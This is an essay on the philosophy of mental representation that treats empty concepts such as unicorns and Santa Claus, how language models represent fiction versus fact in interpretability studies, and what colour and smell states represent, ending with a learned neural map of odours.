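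The state does correlate with other things, such as picture books, toys and the word "unicorn". If a state represented whatever it correlates with best, the child's thought would be about unicorn pictures. This is a worse form of the disjunction problem, because unicorns are not among the state's causes. In the case of the horse and the cow at night, horses were among the causes, and the theorist only had to exclude the others.

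Appealing to a state's function does not immediately help either. If a state's function depends on what it did for earlier members of a lineage, no state can have acquired the function of indicating unicorns by successfully indicating them. A causal chain may also lead back to something real that is not the referent. Saul Kripke observed that our use of the name "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but that children who use the name are probably not referring to him.

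A causal theorist could reply that causation is sufficient for content but not necessary, and that thoughts about unicorns get their content some other way. That reply is reasonable for numbers, which nobody expects to cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories finds the reply ad hoc for unicorns, which would be ordinary physical animals if there were any.

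### Building the concept from parts

Dretske's own suggestion was that a unicorn concept consists of concepts that do refer. People have had causal contact with horses and with horns, and they can combine the two:

x is a unicorn if and only if x is a horse and x has a horn on its forehead.

Each part of the concept refers to something, but nothing satisfies the whole. This explains why the concept is empty but still meaningful, and why it differs from the concept of a dragon.

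Santa Claus is harder to define. He wears red, lives at the North Pole and brings presents, but a film in which he wears green and lives in Finland could still be about him. W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates the beliefs that define a concept from the other beliefs its owner holds. If every belief helps define the concept, two children who disagree about the reindeer have different concepts of Santa. Ryder adds that philosophers have a poor record of defining even everyday concepts, and that people can apparently refer to things, including mythical ones, without knowing what sets them apart. Someone who knows only that Sherlock Holmes is a fictional detective, which is also true of Hercule Poirot, can still think about Holmes.

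Kripke had a further objection that applies even to unicorns. Suppose palaeontologists dug up the bones of a one-horned horse. The definition above implies that they would have discovered that unicorns once existed. Kripke denied this, because the animals might have had no historical connection with the legend, so the match could be a coincidence.

If all content comes either from causal contact with things or from combining parts that have such contact, a state whose content has no parts cannot be about something that does not exist. But content may have parts even when the state that carries it does not. A single neuron could stand for "horse with a horn", provided that the rest of the system treats it as an abbreviation for that phrase. Finding a single direction for Santa Claus in a network's activation space would therefore not refute this compositional view, although its defender would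 have to show how the network unpacks the abbreviation.

### A law without instances

Fodor's theory explains differently how a state can be about unicorns. He held that content depends on laws connecting properties to mental states, and such a law can hold even if nothing has ever had the property. Perhaps it is a law that unicorns would trigger a person's unicorn state if there were any. Pictures of unicorns also trigger it, but on his account they do so only because unicorns would, which is why the state is about the animals and not the pictures. The concept does not have to be built from simpler ones, so even a state without parts could be about something that does not exist.

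The dependence seems to run the wrong way, though, because a child would recognise a live unicorn only because she had seen pictures of one. A defender can answer that Fodor's condition concerns the child's present dispositions, not how she acquired them. But she is disposed to respond to anything that looks like a white horse with a horn, including a horse with a horn glued on. For the law to be about unicorns, there must be a definite property of being a unicorn, and Kripke doubted that there is one. The legend describes the animal's looks and habits but not its anatomy or ancestry, so several quite different possible species would fit it equally well, and nothing determines which of them would be the unicorn.

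Individuals are a more serious difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, laws relate properties, so no law could connect a mental state with the planet Vulcan. The same would hold for Santa Claus. One could speak instead of the property of being Santa Claus, but saying what that property is would require the description that the law was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Characters as things that people made

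Kripke, in lectures in 1973, and Amie Thomasson, in *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999), argued that fictional characters do exist, as abstract things that people create, comparable to a marriage or a law. On this view, Arthur Conan Doyle brought Sherlock Holmes into existence by writing about him. Thomasson holds that Holmes continues to exist as long as there are copies of the stories, or memories of them, and people able to understand them.

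This account explains well how people talk about fiction. "Holmes is a detective" is true according to the stories, while "Holmes is more famous than any real detective" is true of the character itself, even if no story mentions it. The account also suits a causal theorist, because readers have plenty of causal contact with books and storytellers. It can cover the legend of Santa Claus, which has no single author, because many people can create something together, as they did English common law.

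The view that "Santa" refers to an abstract cultural creation has trouble with a child who believes in Santa. She expects a man to come down the chimney, which no abstract object could do. If her thought refers to the cultural creation, she has mistaken an abstraction for a large man with a beard. Her parents' statement that Santa doesn't exist would also be literally false, because the cultural creation does exist. Kripke's answer was that such denials mean that there is no such person. That seems right, but it concedes that the child's thought was about a supposed person, and that this person is what doesn't exist.

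The account gives apparently empty states, whether simple or complex, something to refer to, so it does not explain how a state could refer to nothing. It is also hard to limit to fiction. If writing a novel creates an abstract character, perhaps an astronomer's mistake creates an abstract planet and a chemist's mistake an abstract substance. "Vulcan" and "phlogiston" would then refer, although the people who introduced those words were not making anything up.

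### Content without a relation

Chisholm assumed that being about a unicorn means standing in some relation to one. In 1968 the philosopher Nelson Goodman questioned the same assumption for pictures. A picture of Winston Churchill is related to Churchill, but a "picture of a unicorn" is a unicorn-picture, which is a kind of picture much as a landscape is a kind of painting. A picture can be of that kind even if no unicorn exists.

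In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan discusses Noam Chomsky's view of representation in cognitive science. Chomsky gives the example of a person who forms a mental image of a rotating cube, which may happen because a cube is present, because an experimenter has flashed patterns on a screen, or because the person imagines one. He holds that the word "cube" only sorts internal states by their role in processing, and that it is pointless to ask what those states represent. Egan finds representation without anything represented "problematic at best", because intelligent systems contain all sorts of intermediate states and nothing in Chomsky's account prevents every one of them from counting as a representation.

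Egan herself keeps talk of content but gives it a smaller role. She divides a scientific explanation into a theory and a gloss. Her example of a theory is David Marr's account of early vision, in which a filter calculates how sharply brightness changes across the retinal image. The filter would perform the same calculation if it belonged to the auditory system. The claim that its output represents an edge is a gloss, which scientists add to show how the calculation helps an animal see. If the animal mistakes a shadow for an edge in poor light, the filter has still calculated correctly, and the result is an error only relative to the task of seeing what is where.

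To show how much depends on the audience, she imagines a physical copy of a human visual mechanism on a planet where light behaves differently and the same states vary with shadows instead of edges. A textbook for both planets could use the word "edgedow" to cover edges and shadows. That would be just as scientifically respectable, but readers on either planet would find the book less helpful, because they want to know how animals see the things around them.

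On this view, a state can easily be about a unicorn. In her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan denies that any special relation must hold between a state and what it is about, so even a simple state can be about something that doesn't exist if "unicorn" is the most useful gloss on it. A reader of the precis objected that scientists already interpret a mechanism when they decide which of its correlations matter. Egan replied that scientists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but that the explanation itself need not mention content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call her realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". The view is plausible for the filter but less so for the child at the zoo, who seems to be hoping for a unicorn whether or not any scientist finds it useful to say so.

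Angela Mendelovici also denies that content requires a relation to something in the world, but she treats content as a real feature of the state. She imagines a state that means "intrinsically heavy". Modern physics recognises no such property, since weight depends on gravity. But rocks and anvils reliably trigger the state on Earth, and someone who has it may infer that an anvil would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. We can explain this mistake only if the state misrepresents every object that triggers it. A theory on which the state means "heavy on Earth" makes it accurate, and so cannot explain the inference.

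A compositional theorist can answer that "intrinsically heavy" has two parts. Marc Artiga has defended teleological theories against the argument on other grounds, and Mendelovici has replied to him. She also makes a more general point, which I think is better. If a theory of content allows states to represent only properties that exist, then anyone who accepts the theory and finds a state that represents a property must conclude that the property exists, which is a poor reason to believe in it.

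### Santa Claus in a language model

A language model learns about both Santa Claus and Paris from text, so it is not obvious that the two cases differ. Wentworth and Petersen (2025) discuss the problem in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher. Petersen uses Santa to show that representation cannot consist only of mutual information, but he admits to being "kind of confused" about how the example applies to language models. Researchers could presumably find an internal state that corresponds to Santa and amplify it until the model talks only about Santa. If the model then says that Santa exists, people will call that an error. An encyclopedia can contain errors in this sense too, because its readers expect it to be true. But the model was trained only to predict text, and it may be doing that well.

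Wentworth suggests asking what training optimised a state for, as one asks what evolution selected a heart for, though he does not commit to this approach. It works reasonably well for a horse detector in an image model. It does not support the view that a state for Santa is about Santa himself, since no training example depended on anything he did. Training shaped that state because it helped to predict what people write about him.

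One reader of the dialogue replied that the concept of Santa Claus refers to a cultural idea. Someone who thinks Santa is a green, furry creature who hates fun is wrong, because he will wrongly predict what other people say. Beliefs about Santa also share plenty of mutual information with this cultural idea, so the concept has a referent under the correlational theory after all. Another reader pointed out that a child who believes in Santa can correctly predict how an actor in a shopping centre will behave, and that a child who describes Santa as a desert animal with a venomous stinger is probably talking about a scorpion.

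These replies explain how people can be right or wrong about Santa, but they do not distinguish a believing child from her parents. Both track the same cultural idea and know about the sleigh, but only the child expects presents to arrive even if her parents forget to buy any. They use the state differently, so a description of what it correlates with leaves out part of its content.

For a language model, there are three candidates for what its Santa state refers to:

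- **The man.** The state represents a person who lives at the North Pole. There is no such person, so it is empty.
- **The story.** The state refers to the legend or the character, and "Santa drives a sleigh" is correct because the legend includes it.
- **Patterns of words.** The state refers to regularities in text, such as the tendency of "sleigh" to occur near "Santa".

The last two differ in headlines such as "Santa arrested for shoplifting". An accurate model of newspaper text has to predict such headlines in December, but they are about men in costume and add nothing to the legend.

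Philosophers disagree about whether a model's words refer to anything outside text. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that they may. A person who has only heard a mathematician's name can refer to him because the name was passed down through a chain of speakers. A model's training text has a similar history, which may be enough for the model's word "Paris" to refer to the city. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that a model's internal state can be about the world if it carries information about the world and training selected it for doing so. This is easier to defend when people have rewarded the model for accurate answers.

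These proposals have different consequences for Santa. If a model inherits its referents from human speakers, its word "Santa" refers to whatever theirs does, and every dispute about fictional names applies equally to the model's word. If reference depends on selection, the story is a better candidate for the referent than the man, because people who grade a model's answers about Santa compare them with the story.

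### Do models keep fiction apart from fact?

Models certainly can label fiction when asked. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers asked models whether a named thing was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

For real things, the value was about 0.95 in every model compared. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used a similar measure on 146 real, fictional and newly invented entities, after discarding five that the model had misjudged. Four of those five were newly invented, and one came from known fiction. Such results concern a model's answers, which it could give without any internal state that marks Santa as fictional.

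In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe of the model's internal state separated the two sets perfectly. But one component of the model also separated common real things from obscure ones almost perfectly, so the signal seems to reflect how familiar a name is, and some invented names, such as Santa Claus, are more familiar than some real ones, such as Nauru. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) offers similar evidence. Inside a model, the name "Tesla" brought up "alternating", as in alternating current, while invented names brought up only fragments of themselves.

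Gemma also made little use of the signal. When Galeone and colleagues pushed its internal state along one direction that separated invented things from real ones, it fabricated answers about invented things in about 40% of cases instead of 70%. Pushing along another direction that separated them just as well made fabrication more common. A probe could read the information, but that is weak evidence that the model represents nonexistence.

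Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared invented names with known fiction. They gave 21 models a list of 100 statements to treat as background, then asked whether various true statements were true. When the list placed invented cities in invented countries, the typical model rejected about half of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted. When the list came from fiction (for example, that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean), it rejected 27% of them. Again, known fiction could have had the smaller effect because it is familiar.

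The best evidence about the story as a referent comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. A probe trained on facts about the real world also worked on facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. It sorted statements about Frodo by whether they agreed with the book, but it should have grouped them all together if the model simply treated them as false claims about a real hobbit. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for one kind of truth and hardly at all for the others, so the model does not treat fictional and real-world truth as exactly the same.

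The result does not rule out that the state tracks patterns of words, because a state that tracked agreement with what most texts say would sort the statements about Frodo the same way. The model has access to the book only as text, so sorting by what is true in the story and sorting by word patterns give the same result for most sentences.

Other experiments kept the subject matter simple and changed the context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly altered a model's internal representation of which claims are factual, but conversations in which the model played a role altered it much more. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality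 the cup is red," then copied small parts of the internal state from one example into another. Copying one part changed the colour in the answer, about equally well whether the question concerned Anna's belief or the real cup. Copying a different part switched the answer between Anna's belief and the cup's real colour. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele (2026) found that an intervention trained on one kind of context, such as belief, also worked on others, including fiction.

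These models therefore seem to store "blue" in the same way whether or not anything is blue, and to store where it applies separately. This resembles Goodman's view that a picture's kind does not depend on whether its subject exists. It would also explain how a parent and a child can share a concept of Santa and disagree about whether he exists. But the experiments used small sets of simple sentences, and blue things are common, so the colour does not have to be learned from stories as Santa does.

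## What do states that track colour and smell represent?

Philosophers and scientists disagree about what blueness is, even though people see blue cups every day and a state that represents blue seems to have an obvious referent, unlike a state that represents Santa Claus. Some deny that any cup is blue. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, suspect that this is the most popular opinion among colour scientists. They quote a textbook by Stephen Palmer, who treats colour as a psychological property of visual experiences rather than a physical property of objects.

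Smell raises the same question as colour. People pick ripe tomatoes by colour and throw out sour milk by smell, so the states involved must track something. It is hard to say what, because physics and chemistry often have no single category for things that look the same colour or smell alike.

### Different lights that look alike

The human eye has three types of colour-sensitive cell, called cones, and each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths. A cone's response depends on the total amount of light it absorbs, whatever its wavelength.

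A toy eye shows what follows. Suppose that light comes in only four bands of wavelength, so that four numbers describe any light, one for the intensity in each band. The eye has three receptors with these sensitivities:

- Receptor 1: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- Receptor 2: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Receptor 3: (0, 0, 1, 1)

To find a receptor's response, multiply the intensity in each band by the receptor's sensitivity to that band and add up the results. The light (3, 3, 3, 3) produces 3 + 3 = 6 in every receptor. The light (4, 2, 4, 2) produces 4 + 2 = 6 in receptor 1, 2 + 4 = 6 in receptor 2 and 4 + 2 = 6 in receptor 3. Both lights therefore give (6, 6, 6), and no later processing can tell them apart. The same is true of every light of the form

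(3 + k, 3 − k, 3 + k, 3 − k), with k between −3 and 3.

Each receptor covers two neighbouring bands, so an increase in one band cancels an equal decrease in the other. This makes (6, 0, 6, 0) look the same as (3, 3, 3, 3), even though it has no light in two of the bands.

Colour scientists call two lights metamers when they differ in their mix of wavelengths but match in colour. For example, a mixture of about 6 watts of light at 540 nanometres and about 25 watts at 650 has the same effect on the cones in the human eye as about 10 watts at 580. This is why screens can show yellow by mixing red and green light.

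Most coloured things are surfaces, which reflect light instead of producing it. A surface's reflectance is the proportion of incoming light that it reflects at each wavelength. The table shows how the toy eye responds to two surfaces under two lamps. The second lamp produces no light in the fourth band.

| Reflectance in each band | Response under lamp (10, 10, 10, 10) | Response under lamp (10, 10, 10, 0) |
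|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 6, 3) |
| 40%, 20%, 40%, 20% | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 6, 4) |

Two surfaces can match in colour under one light but not under another. *Closing the Representational Gap* (Parchment 2016) gives the example of two coffee cups that match under incandescent bulbs but not fluorescent ones. A pair can also match for one person but not for another, because the lens of the eye yellows with age.

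Byrne and Hilbert mention evidence that metamers are uncommon among natural objects, although modern dyes and paints produce many near matches. Vision still tracks surfaces fairly well. A tomato looks red in both a sunny garden and a kitchen, although the light reaching the eye differs. In *Color constancy for an unseen surface*, Norman, Akins and colleagues (2014) found evidence that this does not depend on first noticing the colour of the light. They briefly showed people a coloured shape, then a second shape that kept them from consciously seeing the first. The two shapes appeared under different lighting, so they could match either in surface colour or in the light they reflected. The hidden shape influenced responses to the visible one when their surface colours matched, but not when their reflected light matched. If a colour state refers to anything physical, the surface is a better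 candidate than the light entering the eye.

### Similar molecules that smell different

The molecule carvone has two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. They contain the same atoms, bonded in the same order, and boil at the same temperature, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. The receptor proteins in the nose also have a handedness, so a receptor may respond strongly to one form and weakly to the other.

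Molecules with very different structures can smell alike. Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, count at least five structural classes of molecule that smell of musk: large single rings, several rings joined together, molecules with nitro groups, molecules that resemble steroids, and straight chains. Smell has no rule like the one that a sound's pitch rises with its frequency, though a few smells have simple chemical clues, such as sulphur for garlic and amines for fish.

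People cannot tell two metamers apart under the right light, but two musks may smell different and still both be musky, just as a plum and an amethyst are both purple without being exactly the same shade.

### One mixture, two labels

A smell can also change while the molecules stay the same. In 2001 Rachel Herz and Julia von Clef reported an experiment in which people smelled five odours in two sessions, with a pleasant label for each odour in one session and an unpleasant label in the other. *Verbal–Olfactory Interactions*, an essay accompanying the textbook *Sensation & Perception*, describes this design from a later review by Herz. The sessions were a week apart, and one of the odours was a mixture of isovaleric and butyric acids. When the label was "Parmesan cheese", people liked the mixture and said they would eat it. When the label was "vomit", they were disgusted and said they wanted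 to run out of the room. They also refused to believe they had smelled the same chemicals both times.

Stevenson (2011), in *Olfactory illusions*, thinks people were doing more than giving the answers that the labels invited, because the first label had a lasting influence. Pine smelled better as "Christmas tree" than as "toilet cleaner", but people's ratings changed less between the two labels when "toilet cleaner" came first than when "Christmas tree" did. If people had simply answered according to the current label, the order would have made no difference.

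*Verbally Induced Olfactory Illusions Are Not Caused by Visual Processing* (2021) compared how 64 blind and sighted people rated smells given different labels. The average pleasantness rating was 5.96 with a pleasant label, 5.25 with a neutral one and 4.53 with an unpleasant one. The effect was larger in blind people, so it does not depend on picturing the smell's supposed source, such as a piece of cheese or a toilet.

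Pleasantness is only one aspect of a smell. *Odor quality profile is partially influenced by verbal cues* (2019) reports a study in which 96 students rated odours against 146 descriptions of quality, and some saw the word "Cheese" while smelling isovaleric acid. The labels changed only part of an odour's profile of ratings. Other smells can have a similar influence without words. Stevenson describes a chemical, dihydromyrcenol, that smells woodier among citrus odours and more like citrus among woody ones.

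Brain scans suggest that labels can affect fairly early processing of smells. HealthDay's *Science Sniffs Out the Secrets of Scent* reports an experiment in which the label "cheddar cheese" was accompanied by activity in a brain region that processes smells, even when people were breathing clean air. The researchers could not tell whether the words had changed how the brain processed the odour or led people to imagine one.

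Colour also depends on context. A patch that looks brown against a light background looks orange against a dark one. The state's referent may change with the context, as Kitcher thought the referent of "dephlogisticated air" did. Or the referent may be the same property, which looks or smells different in different contexts. Choosing between these possibilities requires a view of what colours and smells are.

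### A physical property that physics has no name for

Byrne and Hilbert argue that colours are physical properties of objects. They look for a property that belongs to the surface, stays the same when the lighting changes and could be worked out from the responses of three types of cone. Reflectance meets these conditions, but metamers show that no single reflectance can be a colour. They therefore identify each colour with a type of reflectance, meaning a set of reflectances that look alike to normal people in normal circumstances. The two surfaces in the table have the same colour if the first lamp counts as normal for the toy eye.

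Objects that produce light need a further adjustment. A stop light's colour has little to do with how it reflects daylight, so Byrne and Hilbert replace reflectance with what they call productance, which includes light that an object emits or lets through. If a lamp reflects a fraction r of the light at some wavelength and emits an amount e of its own, its productance under incoming light of intensity i is

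(r × i + e) / i.

A lamp that reflects 20% and emits 30 units has a productance of 0.5 when the incoming light is 100 units and 3.2 when it is 10 units. It has both properties whatever light is shining on it.

The resulting groups would be of little interest to a physicist, and Byrne and Hilbert admit that similar groupings used in colour measurement look like a "motley jumble". They deny that this makes colours unreal or subjective. On their view, rubies would have had the same type of reflectance if humans had never evolved, even though nobody would have had a reason to group them with tomatoes.

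Many philosophers think the view that colours are types of reflectance leaves out something essential to colour. Purple looks more like blue than like green, and every shade of purple looks both reddish and bluish, whereas one shade of yellow looks neither reddish nor greenish. C. L. Hardin argued that nothing in the physics of reflectance corresponds to these facts. If purple is a type of reflectance, it is unclear why it should have to be a mixture of two other types.

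Byrne and Hilbert reply that colour experience represents objects as having proportions of four magnitudes, which they call R, Y, G and B after red, yellow, green and blue. An orange object might look 60% R and 40% Y, and a purple one 55% R and 45% B. Purple then resembles blue because both have a large share of B, and it differs from green because it has no G. This explains the pattern of similarities well. But if R is a single magnitude because of how human vision sorts reflectances, the structure comes from the visual system. Objects may still have the property, but explaining why it is worth singling out would require mentioning perceivers.

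A similar theory of smell would identify muskiness with belonging to a certain set of molecules. The set would include members of all five structural classes, and the two carvones would belong to different sets from each other. Someone who already accepts gerrymandered colours can accept this too. The labelling experiment is harder to explain, because the acids belonged to the same sets in both sessions. A physicalist could say that the label changed only people's reactions, or that one of the two experiences was inaccurate, though it isn't clear which, since butyric acid occurs in both Parmesan and vomit.

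### A relation to perceivers

Another possibility is that colours depend partly on perceivers. In a simple version that Byrne and Hilbert discuss, yellowness is the disposition to look yellow to typical human beings in daylight. Jonathan Cohen defends a more flexible version in *The Red and the Real* (2009), in which a thing is green only relative to a certain kind of perceiver in certain circumstances.

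Cohen argues mainly from disagreement among normal perceivers. Two people with good colour vision may choose different samples as the purest green, and there seems to be no neutral way to decide between them. If greenness is relative to the perceiver, we don't have to decide. In the toy case, the two surfaces match for the three-receptor eye under the first lamp. Under the same lamp, an eye with an extra receptor sensitive only to the first band would get 3 from one surface and 4 from the other. It would therefore see a difference, and on Cohen's view neither eye would be wrong.

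This account seems to fit smell even better. Musks would share the property of smelling musky to people with certain receptors, and nothing else obviously unites them. The acid mixture could be cheesy to someone who expects Parmesan and repulsive to someone who expects vomit, and both experiences could be accurate.

Byrne and Hilbert object that square things are disposed to look square, yet nobody concludes that squareness is a disposition to look square, and they ask why colour should be different. A relationalist has a better case for smell than for shape. We can check that something is square with a ruler, however it looks, but musks appear to have no comparable property in common apart from their smell. For colour, the answer depends on whether one finds reflectance types a satisfactory account of what things of the same colour share.

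The more serious difficulty is explaining error. Suppose someone puts on amber sunglasses and white paper looks yellow. If colours are relative to every perceiver and every circumstance, the paper really is yellow for her in those glasses, so she has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, because the content has been broadened until every response is correct. Specifying typical perceivers and standard conditions would allow mistakes, but Hardin doubts that anyone can specify them in a principled way. Cohen can reply that ordinary colour words describe how things look to the people and in the conditions that matter to a conversation. The wearer's statement that the paper is yellow would then be false, but this does not explain how her visual state could itself be in error.

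### Systematic error

Colour vision may be wrong about everything it represents as coloured. A tomato seems to have a simple quality spread over its surface, and nothing in the experience suggests a disposition or a mixed set of reflectances. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman argued in 1989 that this quality belongs to visual experience and that we project it onto objects. Mendelovici has argued that colour states may reliably misrepresent, with the same false content each time a person sees something of a certain kind. She used the idea of "intrinsically heavy" to make a similar point.

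Such errors could be useful. If ripe tomatoes all appear to have one nonexistent quality and unripe tomatoes another, a shopper will still choose correctly. So a state's usefulness does not show that its content is true.

The usual argument that colour experience is in error relies on causation. A tomato's reflectance, microscopic structure and effects on perceivers seem to explain our experience of it completely, so a further property of redness would contribute nothing. Since we perceive only properties that help to cause our experiences, we have no reason to think that tomatoes are red. Byrne and Hilbert reply that this assumes that redness is not the reflectance, which is the point at issue. They also criticise the claim that we project colours from our own minds, because nothing in the brain is red and circular when someone sees a red, circular afterimage. They think it more defensible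 to say that nothing is coloured, just as there are no witches and no phlogiston.

If every colour experience is false, it is hard to say what is wrong with an ordinary colour illusion. In neon colour spreading, a white area looks pink because of the lines around it. An error theorist needs some other way to distinguish this from seeing a pink shirt, and the obvious one is that the shirt has the kind of surface the state usually tracks, while the white area does not. A physicalist will then ask why the state didn't represent that kind of surface all along. Mendelovici's general answer is that tracking explains why a state is useful, while its content explains how things seem to the person and what she infers.

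There is some doubt whether smell can be mistaken. Stevenson traces the suggestion that there are no olfactory illusions to the philosophers Clare Batty and William Lycan. He disagrees and thinks that people rarely notice them, partly because they cannot check. People can measure two lines to see whether they are the same length, but no instrument measures how an odour ought to smell. The labelling experiment is therefore weaker evidence of illusion than it first appears. It shows that something other than the mixture changed, but we can call a response mistaken only if we know what the correct response would be.

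A clearer example is a demonstration from 1899. Edwin Slosson, a chemistry professor at the University of Wyoming, poured distilled water over cotton during a lecture and told his students it was a chemical with a strange odour. According to Sensation & Perception, three quarters of the class had raised their hands within a minute to show they could smell it. Some may have been copying their neighbours, but any who really experienced a smell were presumably wrong to think there was an odorous chemical in the air.

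David Papineau denies that being conscious is enough to make such experiences true or false. On his view, as Mendelovici (2023) explains in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, sensory experiences are states of a person that correlate with things in the world but do not essentially involve a relation to them. The experience of smelling mint would then be neither accurate nor inaccurate in itself. This is easier to accept for a smell than for the sight of a red tomato, because the redness appears to be on a particular object at a particular place. The view also leaves open whether the state acquires accuracy conditions from the way the rest of the brain uses it.

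### Senses that serve the animal's needs

In 1996 the philosopher Kathleen Akins argued that these debates rest on a mistaken picture of the senses, in which a sense is like a measuring instrument. Parchment summarises her three requirements for such an instrument. Its readings should be reliable, so that the same reading goes with the same external state. They should also preserve structure, so that equal changes outside produce equal changes inside, and be "servile", meaning that the animal's interests do not bias them.

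Akins tested this picture against the sense of temperature, which fails all three requirements. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to lukewarm water, the hand from the cold water feels warmer. A slow descent into a cold lake does not feel like a steady change, because some parts of the body have many more cold receptors than others. A cold receptor can also fire at the same rate at two different temperatures, one above and one below the temperature at which it fires fastest. When the skin warms suddenly, a warm receptor fires rapidly and then settles to a lower rate, even if the temperature stays high.

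An animal has good reasons to respond this way, although a thermometer that did so would be useless. Rapid changes can damage tissue, and overheating is more dangerous for the brain than for the feet. The lecture slides *What is Represented in the Brain* quote Akins's description of the system as "one solution to man's various thermal needs". She calls such senses narcissistic because their responses depend on what a stimulus means for the animal. At some points she even suggests that they may not represent anything.

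*More than Mere Colouring* (Akins and Hahn, 2014) applies a related idea to colour. It rejects the assumption that information about wavelength is mainly for seeing things as coloured. Akins and Hahn think this information helps with vision in general, and that sorting surfaces into reds and greens is only one of its benefits. If so, a neuron that responds to differences in wavelength may be helping the animal find the edge of a leaf, and the question of which colour it represents may have no answer.

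Smell also seems to suit this approach. Stevenson and two colleagues gave people a sweetened drink that smelled of durian, a fruit whose odour can seem fruity, cheesy or like vomit. People drank more of it after unpleasant odours than after pleasant ones. Their response depended on whether the drink was better or worse than what they had just smelled, which may be what matters when choosing between foods. But the smell of durian also helps people find the fruit, which requires a fairly stable connection between the smell and something outside the body.

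Akins is right, I think it fair to say, that a useful sense need not track any property that a physicist would measure.

But her examples do not show that the sense of temperature has no referent. A cold receptor's activity might mean "too cold for this patch of skin", which is true or false depending on the skin and its surroundings. *What is Represented in the Brain* raises a similar objection to her point that the brain constantly readjusts its receptors. A detector whose sensitivity changes can still detect something if whatever uses its signal takes the current sensitivity into account. Millikan's theory, which starts from what a state's consumer does with it, also allows a sense to represent the world by serving the animal's needs.

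Akins also doubts that people's ability to think about stable objects with lasting properties simply comes from decoding the senses. Someone can learn what temperature is by using thermometers and studying physics, even though no receptor in her skin ever measured it. A person's concept can therefore refer to a scientific property even if the sensory states that first led her to care about that property do not refer to it.

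### A learned map of odours

In 2023 Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a molecule smells from its structure. The network has no nose and doesn't need food, and we know what data it was trained on, so one might expect its states to be easier to interpret than a person's.

The training data came from two fragrance catalogues, which together described about 5,000 molecules with 138 labels such as "creamy" and "grassy". The network received each molecule as a graph, with atoms as the points and chemical bonds as the lines between them. It combined information from neighbouring atoms over several steps and produced 256 numbers for the whole molecule. A final layer used these numbers to predict the labels. The 256 numbers give each molecule a point in a space that Lee and colleagues call the principal odour map. Molecules that smell of jasmine lie close together within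 a larger floral region, although their structures may differ considerably.

To test the network on new molecules, Lee and colleagues trained a panel of at least 15 people to rate odours using 55 words. The panel smelled 400 molecules that were not in the training data, rating each twice. Lee and colleagues excluded 77 of these molecules, mostly because their smell was too weak or because the samples were, or might have been, contaminated. For 53% of the remaining 323, the network's prediction was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's ratings were. An older type of model trained on the same data did so for 41%. The network performed within the human range on every word except "musk".

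A harder test used 41 trios of molecules in which the two with the most similar structures were not the two that smelled most alike. The network predicted this mismatch in only half of the trios, but the older model did so in 19%. The network had therefore learned something about smell that ordinary measures of chemical similarity miss.

*Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, a later companion study by some of the same researchers, found that the map could help predict how the receptors, brains and behaviour of many other species respond to odours. It also linked nearby points on the map to metabolism, the chemical reactions by which living things turn one substance into another. Several of the researchers moved to a company, Osmo, to develop the technology commercially. The original map covered only single molecules, but a 2025 model, POMMix, extended it to mixtures.

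### What does a point on the map refer to?

A point cannot refer only to the molecule that produced it, because different molecules can produce the same point. The network's description of a molecule listed properties such as each atom's element, charge and number of bonds, and none of the listed properties distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image. The two carvones, which are mirror images of each other, would therefore get the same point. For the network, they are like the lights (3, 3, 3, 3) and (4, 2, 4, 2), but people can smell the difference between the carvones.

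Some differences between points may also have no effect on the network's predictions. If its final layer computes each of the 138 labels from a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, as such layers usually do, there are at least 256 − 138 = 118 independent directions in which a point could move without changing any prediction. Lee and colleagues found that suitably weighted distances on the map predict how similar people judge two odours to be, but this does not imply that every coordinate has a meaning of its own.

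A point might instead refer to a physical property shared by all the molecules that land on or near it. This is the counterpart of Byrne and Hilbert's theory of colour, and the property would be just as gerrymandered. Impure samples complicate this proposal. One sample in the human test smelled buttery to the panel, but chemical analysis showed that the smell came from a contaminant, diacetyl. Lee and colleagues estimate that contaminants significantly affected the smell of about 31% of their samples. If the catalogues contain similar mistakes, the positions of some points depend on molecules that the network never received as input.

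The relational answer fits the training better. Training adjusted the network to predict the words that people use for a molecule's smell, so a point plausibly represents how the molecule smells to people on average. The map ignores differences between individuals and concentration, which can change an odour's character, and it has no input for a label such as "vomit". Lee and colleagues compare the map with the Munsell system, which arranges colour samples by how they look. A Munsell position specifies a colour's appearance but not which wavelengths are present.

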